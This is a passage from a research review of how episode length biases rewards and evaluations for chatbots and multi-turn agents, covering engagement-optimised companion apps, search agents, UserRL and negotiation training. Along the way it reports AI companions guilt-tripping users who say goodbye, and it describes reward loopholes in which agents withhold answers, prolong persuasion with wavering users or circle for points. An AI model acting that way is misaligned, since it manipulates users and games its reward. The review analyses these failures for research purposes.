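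Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, compared length with users' opinions. They recorded about 45,000 exchanges between people and chatbots, let users vote individual replies up or down, and trained new chatbots on the recordings. In a conversation of N utterances, their length reward for utterance n is

γᴺ⁻ⁿ × N.

With the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.5, the ninth utterance in a conversation of ten receives a reward of 5 and the first receives 0.02. Replies shortly before the user left therefore get most of the credit for how long the user stayed.

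Upvoted replies did not have higher length rewards, and Jaques and colleagues left length out of their final combination of eight rewards. They also trained a chatbot on length alone. Users gave it a total of 13.6 on five scales from 1 to 7, compared with 15.4 for a chatbot trained to elicit positive sentiment from users and 18.6 for the original model. The difference between the two trained chatbots could be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 1.8 and 1.5 points. All eight chatbots trained on a single reward scored below the original model, so the training method probably explains some of the drop. The votes are better evidence than these ratings that length does not indicate satisfaction.

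### Chai's trial with live users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), its researchers state that they prioritize engagement to retain users. Their main measure is mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. Maximizing it is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of 1 per turn and maximizing the sum.

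The chatbot writes four candidate replies, a second model scores them, and the app shows the user the one with the highest score. The chatbot's parameters are not updated to maximize this score. The scoring model was trained on past replies, each labelled 1 if the user sent at least K more messages and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all. The replies just before the user leaves are labelled 0, although they get the most credit under Jaques and colleagues' formula.

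Small improvements in single replies can lengthen conversations considerably. If each reply keeps the user talking with probability p, the average number of user messages is 1 / (1 − p). Raising p from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the average from 10 to 12.5.

In a thirty-day trial, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different scoring models. One model predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version, and a third whether both would happen. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

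| What the scoring model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scoring model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest increase in retention. The model that predicted acceptance hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The three groups don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that longer conversations translate into higher retention.

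Conversation length also depends on more than the quality of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with a two-second delay they became 6% shorter.

Retention doesn't measure benefit either, since people may return to an app out of habit. The trial shows that length and retention don't always rise together, but it doesn't show which scoring model was best for users.

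### Agents that need more turns to search

The case for longer interactions is stronger when an agent's task has a checkable answer. Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer legal questions by searching Singapore court judgments. At each turn, the agent can search by keyword, search by meaning or read part of a document.

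| Agent | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 53% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 85% | 6.2 |

The trained model beat two of the leading commercial models of 2025, but it had an advantage because it had been trained with these tools and documents, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging its answers.

The agent's average number of turns rose from 3.7 to 6.2 even though the reward favoured short episodes. A correct answer with proper citations earned between 1 and 2 points, earning more if it took fewer turns, and an incorrect answer earned between −1 and 0.

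Kalyan and Andrews also forced agents to answer after a fixed number of turns, from one to ten. Accuracy rose with the number of turns allowed, although the untrained model levelled off after six. Because the experimenters set the limit, harder questions can't explain the difference. The value of an extra turn depended on how well the agent could use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the trained model with fewer than five turns, but worse with more.

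When training limited episodes to two turns, the share that cited the correct documents stayed around 10–15%, whereas without this limit it rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps. Kalyan and Andrews explain that agents limited to two turns gave too few correct answers for GRPO to learn from. This is a reason to allow long episodes in training, even for an agent that should later work quickly.

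Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, studied agents that operate websites. They first tested an untrained 12-billion-parameter model. Whenever it declared a task finished, they asked it to check again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Using the same computation for longer reasoning or for more candidate actions at each step raised the success rate by less than 3%. They explain that an extra action can reveal new information, while extra reasoning only reorganizes what the agent already has.

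The test used 62 tasks, so a gain of five percentage points is about three tasks. Checking again lowered success on map tasks, and repeated checks sometimes made the agent replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Shen and colleagues then trained the model with different turn caps, rewarding only success. The table gives results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites.

| Turn cap during training | Success |
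|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

With a cap of 30 from the start, episodes became much longer and the success rate fell below that of the untrained model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to aimless exploration, because it is hard to tell which of many steps led to a success. When they raised the cap gradually under the same reward, episodes first became shorter, then longer, and the success rate improved as they lengthened.

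The value of longer episodes also varied between websites. Compared with a constant cap of 10, the rising cap increased success from 25.7% to 57.1% on a recipe site but reduced it from 74.1% to 48.3% on Amazon. It also reduced success on GitHub. Shen and colleagues found that the agent sometimes went to a search engine instead of using a site's own filters and picked up distracting information there.

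### Why records of length can mislead

More recently, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen leading models on 413 legal research questions written by experts. Across models, more turns and tool calls did not predict higher accuracy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly.

This result is consistent with Kalyan and Andrews, who varied the turn limit for each model, whereas Drozdov and colleagues compared different models. A better model may find in four turns what a weaker one misses in ten, so each model could still benefit from extra turns even if the models that use the most turns aren't the most accurate.

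The same problem can arise in the records of a single agent. Suppose an agent takes 3 turns on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and takes 10 turns on hard questions and gets 40% right. Its long episodes fail more often, but if stopping after 3 turns would reduce its accuracy on hard questions to 20%, the extra turns double its success there. A designer who penalized length because of these records would make the agent worse.

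### When the user says goodbye

Conversation length can overstate how well an agent is doing, because the agent can influence whether the user stays. Suppose a user leaves as soon as they get a good answer, and otherwise has a 20% chance of giving up after each turn. An agent that gives a good answer immediately has a one-turn conversation, while one that never does averages 1 / 0.2 = 5 turns, so rewarding length favours never answering. Summing positive turn rewards creates the same incentive. The agent might also prolong the conversation by giving the answer in small pieces or discouraging the user from leaving.

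Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones.

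They then audited six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. This is the clearest evidence that a longer conversation can be worse for the user, although the factor of 14 applies only to engagement after a goodbye, which is otherwise very low.

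The audit shows how the apps behave, but not that a training reward caused the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the companies have an incentive, since they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements. But a company could also write such replies into a character's instructions, or a model could imitate the clingy characters in its training text. Most of the apps offer many characters, and users write some of them.

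Chai's 2023 paper describes a mechanism that could produce this behaviour. A scoring model that predicts whether the user will answer should score "before you go" higher than a simple goodbye. But the audit came later and covered only the replies, so it can't show whether Chai still chose them this way. To establish the cause, researchers would need to compare responses to a goodbye from versions of the same chatbot with and without the reward for continuing.

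### A reward that made a model say goodbye

Meta made such a comparison for a different reward and found the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to earn "love" reactions, heart emojis users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. They chose this signal partly because it correlates with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

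A reward model predicts the probability that a reply will receive a heart. Han and colleagues combined this prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. They tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
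| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, a user greeted the model, and it replied that it was nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" in several replies in a row when the user's messages made no sense.

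People often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the language model learned to produce farewells.

The extra goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts. Even if a goodbye doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of replies with goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, and hearts rose by 28%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, so the tendency to end conversations was largely a side effect.

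The reward scores each reply separately, so no rule for combining turn rewards was involved. Chai's scoring model also scores single replies, but it lengthened conversations because it was trained to predict whether the user would continue. A length bias can therefore come from whatever the reward correlates with, and changing the aggregation rule would not remove it. Averaging the predicted hearts over a conversation would still favour farewells. Summing them would also add pressure towards longer conversations, because every further reply has some chance of a heart.

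Han and colleagues measured the content of replies but not the number of turns in each conversation, so users may have ignored the goodbyes and carried on. The length of the replies stayed within 2% of the original.

### Varying length at random

To find out whether longer interactions are worth having, researchers would need to vary their length at random and measure the benefit to users separately. For example, an assistant could offer to finish early with randomly chosen users and later with the rest. Researchers could then check whether each user's problem was solved, or ask users a week later whether the time was well spent.

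They should compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including users who left early or ignored the offer. Comparing people by how long they actually talked would again mix the effect of length with differences between users and problems. If the groups have average lengths L₀ and L₁ and average benefits B₀ and B₁, the benefit of an extra turn is

(B₁ − B₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

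Suppose one group averages 6 turns and rates the help it received 7.0 out of 10, and the other averages 10 turns and rates it 7.4. Each extra turn then adds 0.1 points on average. If the time a turn takes is worth 0.15 points to the user, the longer conversations are not worth having, even though they help more.

The formula assumes that the assignment affects users only by changing the length of the interaction. A manipulative farewell violates this assumption because it can also annoy the user. It would also be better to test several lengths, because comparing only two groups might not reveal if the first few extra turns are useful and later ones are not.

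Kalyan and Andrews' forced-answer tests come closest to this design. They checked answers at ten limits, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many turns are worth a user's time. For companion chatbots, the benefit is harder to define, and neither retention nor hearts can stand in for it. If researchers could measure the benefit of a turn to the user, they could use it to set the per-turn penalty instead of guessing. The results from different websites suggest they would need a separate estimate for each kind of task.

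## How evaluation scores differ from the training reward

Researchers rarely evaluate an agent with exactly the reward they used to train it. A training reward has to give the agent something to learn from, so it often includes credit for small steps, such as asking a useful question. Users care about the result and perhaps how long it took. Researchers also want to compare their agents with earlier ones, so they need to use the same measure as the earlier work.

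An evaluation that reports only the success rate can hide a change in episode length. Suppose training on summed turn rewards leads an agent to take 12 turns per task instead of 6, while its success rate stays at 70%. The evaluation score stays the same even though the episodes are twice as long. Evaluating with the training reward can mislead too. If a success earns 1 and every turn earns 0.1, the average score rises from 1.3 to 1.9, although the agent completes no more tasks.

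### Training and testing in UserRL

Qian and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in five of their eight UserRL environments and tested them in all eight. The episode score in training was either the plain sum of the turn rewards or the discounted sum with γ = 0.8. With this discount, a reward on the tenth turn keeps 13% of its value, and a reward on the sixteenth, the last turn allowed, keeps 3.5%. Neither version included a per-turn penalty.

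GPT-4o simulated the user in the tests. Training used Qwen3-32B instead, because one run needs about four million replies and a commercial model would have cost too much. In six environments, the test score was the plain sum of turn rewards, regardless of the rule used in training. In TravelGym, where the agent books a trip, and TauGym, where it handles customer requests with tools, the score was the correctness of the final result, as in the benchmarks they come from. These two environments contain 636 of the 1,010 test tasks, so the plain sum has a weight of only 37% in the overall average.

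TravelGym has the largest gap between the training reward and the evaluation score. In training, the agent earns 0.2 for a question that brings out one of the user's preferences, 0.2 for a successful search, 0.8 for an acceptable booking and 1.0 for the best one, so five good questions earn as much as the best booking. The evaluation counts only the bookings, so it would not show whether an agent had learned to ask more questions than it needs.

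TravelGym and TauGym use the same test data and measures as the original benchmarks, but their results are not comparable with earlier work. Even leading commercial models scored much lower in them than in the originals. Qian and colleagues suggest that the new tool interface makes the tasks harder, and that earlier results may partly reflect leaked test data.

The table compares models that differ only in how training scored the episode. Within an episode, every turn received equal credit.

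| Model | Episode score in training | Average test score | Effective turns | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Discounted sum | 0.5652 | 6.65 | 0.6516 |
| 8 billion | Sum | 0.5076 | 6.18 | 0.4530 |
| 4 billion | Discounted sum | 0.5269 | 6.13 | 0.6423 |
| 4 billion | Sum | 0.4656 | 5.39 | 0.5118 |

The models trained on the discounted sum had higher average test scores, even though the test score doesn't discount. This difference is useful because, if the test had also discounted, those models could have scored higher simply because they were trained on the rule used to test them.

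The reason discounting helped is less clear. Qian and colleagues argue that the discounted sum better captures the value of intermediate steps that lead to a reward. But every turn gets equal credit, so a discounted episode score cannot single out those steps. Another possibility is that discounting gives different scores to attempts with the same plain sum. In FunctionGym, the agent must work out a hidden rule that maps four numbers to a result, and only a correct answer earns a reward. A success on turn 4 and one on turn 14 have the same sum, but their discounted scores are 0.51 and 0.05. A group in which every attempt succeeds can therefore still produce a training signal. In the tests, the larger model solved 33 of 78 FunctionGym tasks after training on the discounted sum and 21 after training on the plain sum.

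Qian and colleagues give one score per setting, without a margin of error, and some differences are tiny. In TelepathyGym, where the agent guesses what the user is thinking of, the two larger models solved 23 and 22 of 41 tasks. Changing who played the user made a much bigger difference. The model trained on the discounted sum solved 32 when five doctoral students replaced GPT-4o. The students were told not to reveal the answer but sometimes gave hints, whereas GPT-4o usually answered only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

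### Measures that ignore the turns after the last reward

Effective turns are the number of turns a model takes to reach its last non-zero reward, averaged over the test tasks. In both pairs, the model trained on the discounted sum had more effective turns than the other, even though discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards.

A model can raise its effective turns by earning a reward in more of its episodes, as well as by taking longer to earn each one. Suppose one agent earns a reward in half of its episodes, always on turn 12, and another earns one in every episode, always on turn 7. If an episode without any reward counts as zero, the first agent has 6 effective turns and the second has 7, although the second always earns its reward sooner. The models trained on the discounted sum did earn more, so their higher effective turns may come from additional successes rather than slower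 ones.

Where the discount is applied also seems to matter. Another version of the larger model used discounted rewards for each turn's credit as well as for the episode score. Its average test score was 0.5539, close to the 0.5652 in the table, with only 5.11 effective turns.

The time-weighted score multiplies the reward on turn i by 1 / (i + 1) before adding the rewards up. If the first turn is i = 1, the travel conversation with rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 scores

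1.0 / 2 + 0.7 / 3 + 0.4 / 4 = 0.83.

An irrelevant question at the start would delay all three rewards by one turn and lower the score from 0.83 to 0.59, while the same question at the end would not change the score.

The weights in the time-weighted score resemble the discount used in training. A reward on the fifth turn counts 33% as much as one on the first turn in the time-weighted score, and 41% as much under a discount factor of 0.8. Every model trained on the discounted sum had a higher time-weighted score than every model trained on the plain sum, but the discounted-sum models had been trained to maximize something very similar to that score. Their advantage on the undiscounted test score is therefore better evidence that discounting improved the outcome.

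The time-weighted averages and the average test scores probably count different rewards. No weight is greater than 1, so an episode's time-weighted score cannot exceed its plain sum. Yet the larger model trained on the discounted sum has a time-weighted average of 0.6516 and an average test score of 0.5652. Giving each environment, rather than each task, equal weight raises the average test score only to 0.645, still below the time-weighted average. The most likely cause is TravelGym, whose turn rewards include questions and searches that its test score leaves out.

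None of these measures changes if an agent keeps going after it has earned its last reward. An agent that earns all its rewards by turn 3 and then talks until turn 16 has the same plain sum, effective turns and time-weighted score as one that stops on turn 3. Qian and colleagues don't report the total number of turns, so it is unclear from their results whether training on the sum prolonged conversations.

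### What the printed advantage formula would train

The comparison between the sum and the discounted sum depends on how the episode score enters the training update. Qian and colleagues print the advantage of a token in turn t as

(r̃ₜ − m) / (s + η),

where r̃ₜ is the credit assigned to the turn, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, as before, and η is a tiny constant. With equal credit, r̃ₜ is the same constant c for every turn of every episode. Every token in the group then has the same advantage, whether its episode went well or badly.

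Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 1, so that m and s are both 0.5, and let c be 1. Ordinary GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, but the printed formula gives all four +1. Under the printed formula, an attempt's own score affects its advantage only through the group's mean and standard deviation, and in the wrong direction. If one of the failures had succeeded, all four advantages would fall to +0.58.

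The printed objective also averages over the tokens of each episode. With a constant advantage, this averaging favours shorter episodes when c is above the group's mean and longer episodes when c is below it. Taken literally, the objective would train the model on length and hardly at all on success.

The training almost certainly didn't use the formula as printed. The rewards rose during training, and Qian and colleagues describe equal credit as mirroring the original GRPO, which compares each episode's score with the group's mean. The printed formula works at the first turn of the version in which each turn's credit is its discounted future reward, because that credit equals the discounted episode score there. The formula may have been written for that version, and it needs the episode score in place of c when all turns get equal credit.

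Readers can determine which calculation produced the results only from the released training code. Checking the standard GRPO function in verl, the open-source library UserRL builds on, is not enough, because verl lets researchers register their own advantage calculation. The pairs in the table are a fair comparison of the sum and the discounted sum if the code standardizes each episode's own score, but not if it follows the printed formula.

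### An average that includes scores above 1

In seven of the environments, the average test scores lie between 0 and 1. The exception is IntentionGym, where the rewards for the missing details add up and the larger model trained on the discounted sum averages 1.82.

The overall average weights each environment by its number of test tasks. IntentionGym has 40 of the 1,010 tasks, or 4%, but supplies 13% of this model's total score. If every environment had equal weight, it would supply 35%.

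Including IntentionGym has little effect on the main comparison. With it, the larger models average 0.565 after training on the discounted sum and 0.508 after training on the plain sum. Without it, the averages are 0.514 and 0.461. The ranking of all fifteen models that Qian and colleagues tested is the same either way. But IntentionGym scores can exceed 1, so the overall average is not a proportion. An untrained model with four billion parameters scores 1.74 in IntentionGym, which adds 0.07 to its overall average of 0.29. Dividing each conversation's score by the highest score available for that request would put all eight environments on one scale.

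### Separating the outcome from the speed

Unlike a success rate, a discounted test score depends on length, but it cannot show how much of an improvement comes from length. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reporting the outcome both with and without the discount.

The training tasks were six negotiations, such as selling a used item or dividing camping supplies. In each of four rounds, the current agent held 400 conversations with another language model. A separate model learned from these conversations to predict the discounted final reward that each reply would lead to. GRPO then made replies with a higher predicted reward more likely, so the agent did not need a simulated user during the update itself.

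The only reward comes at the end, and its size depends on the deal. A seller, for example, receives the sale price divided by the asking price, or 0 without a deal. The episode score is

0.9ᵀ⁻¹ × r,

where r is the final reward and T the length of the conversation. In the conversation lengths that Jiang and colleagues report, each message from either side counts as a turn, so their cap of ten turns allows about five exchanges.

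A higher score can come from more agreements, better deals or shorter conversations. The next table gives the score and the agreement rate before training and in the last round. The last column shows how much shorter the conversations would have to be to explain the part of the increase that is not due to more agreements, assuming that the deals did not improve and that the discount applies to every message.

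| Negotiation | Score | Agreement rate | Fewer messages that would explain the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a used item | 0.38 → 0.56 | 82.5% → 97.8% | 2.1 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.77 → 0.98 | 94.0% → 98.9% | 1.8 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.55 → 0.64 | 81.2% → 87.3% | 0.8 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.39 → 0.48 | 66.2% → 75.5% | 0.7 |
| Job offer | 0.26 → 0.36 | 84.0% → 97.8% | 1.6 |
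| Project agreement | 0.55 → 0.66 | 81.2% → 95.6% | 0.2 |

For used items, the score rose by a factor of 1.47. The agreement rate rose by a factor of 1.19, which leaves a factor of about 1.24 to explain. With a discount of 0.9 per message, closing the same deals at the same prices about two messages sooner could account for the rest. Conversations did become shorter, and in most of the negotiations they averaged three to five messages by the last round.

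The undiscounted reward rose in all six negotiations, so the agents did not only become faster. Jiang and colleagues conclude that they also reached better deals. The undiscounted reward alone doesn't prove this, because a conversation without a deal counts as 0 and the average also rises when more conversations end in a deal. The evidence is strongest for the money-splitting game, which had one of the two largest gains. Agents already agreed in 94% of its conversations, so more agreements could have raised the average by at most 6%. Averaging only the conversations that end in a deal would separate better deals from more frequent ones, as long as the new agreements come from similar scenarios.

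The transcripts show how an agent can reach a better outcome in fewer messages. In one scenario, the untrained agent and its partner repeatedly went over their point totals and had no deal after 11 messages. After training, the agent asked what the partner wanted and proposed a complete split in its next message, and the partner accepted. They reached the deal in four messages, and each side got 8 of 10 possible points.

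Cullen and colleagues similarly measured how well an agent did at each episode length separately from which length it chose. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, speed also affected the choice of model, because they tested each method's version from the training round with the highest discounted score. For the project agreement, this version scored 0.65 on new scenarios, while the version from the last round scored 0.51, little better than the 0.48 before training.

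The discount also affects comparisons between training methods. MT-KTO, a competing method, trained only on whether a conversation ended in agreement, not on the speed or size of the deal. The main comparison scored it on discounted reward, but it still scored higher on camping supplies, with 0.54 against 0.45.

### How games are scored

Benchmarks score agents in very different ways, even in games, which seem easier to score than conversations. Wang and Ammanabrolu reported the share of text adventures that their agents won, while Yuan and colleagues used a scale on which 100 means perfect play. UserRL and the negotiation experiments use several other scoring rules.

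| Game | What the score counts | Effect of a slow result |
|---|---|---|
| TelepathyGym: guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for a correct guess | None before the cap |
| TurtleGym: explain a mysterious story | The best explanation so far, from 0 to 1 | None before the cap |
| PersuadeGym: change the user's opinion | Steps towards disagreement, divided by 6 | None before the cap |
| Splitting a sum of money | The agent's share, divided by half the total | Lower score through the discount |

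In TelepathyGym, a wrong guess earns 0 and the game continues. A player who names the right animal on the first guess scores 1, and so does one who has already named nine others. The score is therefore the chance of success within the 16-turn cap, and a different cap would change it.

TurtleGym and PersuadeGym both reward progress but treat lost progress differently. TurtleGym gives a reward only when an explanation beats the agent's best one so far, so the rewards can never add up to more than the best explanation's score. PersuadeGym gives a reward of one sixth for each step the user takes towards disagreement and subtracts nothing when the user moves back. A user who moves from neutral to partial disagreement, returns to neutral and then partly disagrees again therefore yields two sixths instead of one. With wavering users, an agent can collect more reward by prolonging the argument, and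 this would count as better persuasion in the test, which simply sums the rewards.

The ranking of two agents can also reverse when the benchmark's measure changes. In a hypothetical game, the player collects coins in a maze and wins by reaching the exit, which ends the game.

| Agent | Games won | Points per game | Turns per game | Points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80%** | 12 | 6 | **2.0** |
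| B | 30% | **24** | **20** | 1.2 |

Agent B earns more total points and survives more turns, but agent A wins more games and earns more points per turn. Points per turn here means all points divided by all turns. Averaging the rates of individual games could give a different result.

In general, the agent that scores more in total scores less per turn whenever it takes proportionally more turns than it gains in points. In symbols, B leads on the total and A on the rate if

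1 < R_B / R_A < n_B / n_A,

where R is an agent's average total and n its average number of turns. Here the ratio of the points is 2 and the ratio of the turns is 3.33.

If only points matter, the choice between the agents depends on how many points to deduct for each turn. B earns 12 more points and takes 14 more turns, so it is better if the deduction is less than 12 / 14 = 0.86 points per turn. Reporting this break-even deduction is more informative than choosing one of the two rankings, because readers can compare it with the deduction they would choose. If the goal is to reach the exit, the points are irrelevant, as they were when OpenAI's boat outscored human players by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

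Such reversals also occur in published results. Among the UserRL models trained on the plain sum, the larger one has the higher average test score (0.5076 against 0.4656), but the smaller one has the higher time-weighted score (0.5118 against 0.4530). In Casanueva and colleagues' dialogue tests, the method with the higher success rate scored slightly lower once a point was deducted for each turn.

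### What a report needs

A reader can look for length bias only if the report describes the training reward, the evaluation score and the episodes behind them. The training rule includes the turn rewards, the aggregation rule, the discount factor or per-turn penalty, and how the update weights long and short episodes. The evaluation rule includes how failures are treated and which saved version of the model is tested. The next table shows how much of this information is available for the two main cases.

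| Information | UserRL | Negotiation experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule | Given, but the printed advantage formula is doubtful | Given |
| Evaluation rule | Given | Given, with and without the discount |
| Number of turns | Up to the last reward only | Average per round |
| Turns in successes and failures | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Turn cap | 16 | 10 messages |
| Who ended the episode | Not given | Agreement rate only |

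The average number of turns per episode can stay the same even if successful episodes get longer, because the success rate may also change. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its episodes, taking 6 turns each, and reaches the 16-turn cap in the rest. Its average is 10 turns. After training, it succeeds in 80% of episodes, taking 8.5 turns each, and its failures still last 16. The average is still 10, although successes now take 2.5 more turns.

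The longer successes may be harmless if the agent now solves harder tasks that need more turns. To check this, researchers can take the tasks the agent solved both before and after training and compare how many turns it used each time. They should also report the spread of turn counts. An agent that averages 8 turns could take 8 on every task, or 2 on three fifths of its tasks and 17 on the rest.

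If 40% of episodes end at the turn cap, the average number of turns understates how long the agent would have continued without it. Reporting this percentage alerts readers to the problem, and a second test with a higher cap shows what the agent does with the additional turns.

Knowing who or what ended an episode helps distinguish behaviours that produce the same number of turns. A five-turn conversation might end because the agent gave its final answer, because the user left, or because the environment detected success or an error. If training shortens conversations and the agent gives up more often, it may have learned to avoid a per-turn penalty, while if users leave more often, the agent may have become less helpful. In the negotiation experiments, the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between conversations in which one side broke off the talks and those in which both sides talked until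 the cap without reaching a deal.

Researchers usually have this information already, because training systems record each turn's reward and why the episode stopped. If they publish these records and the final outcomes for their test episodes, readers can calculate the sum, mean, discounted sum or success rate and see whether the ranking of the agents depends on which measure is used.
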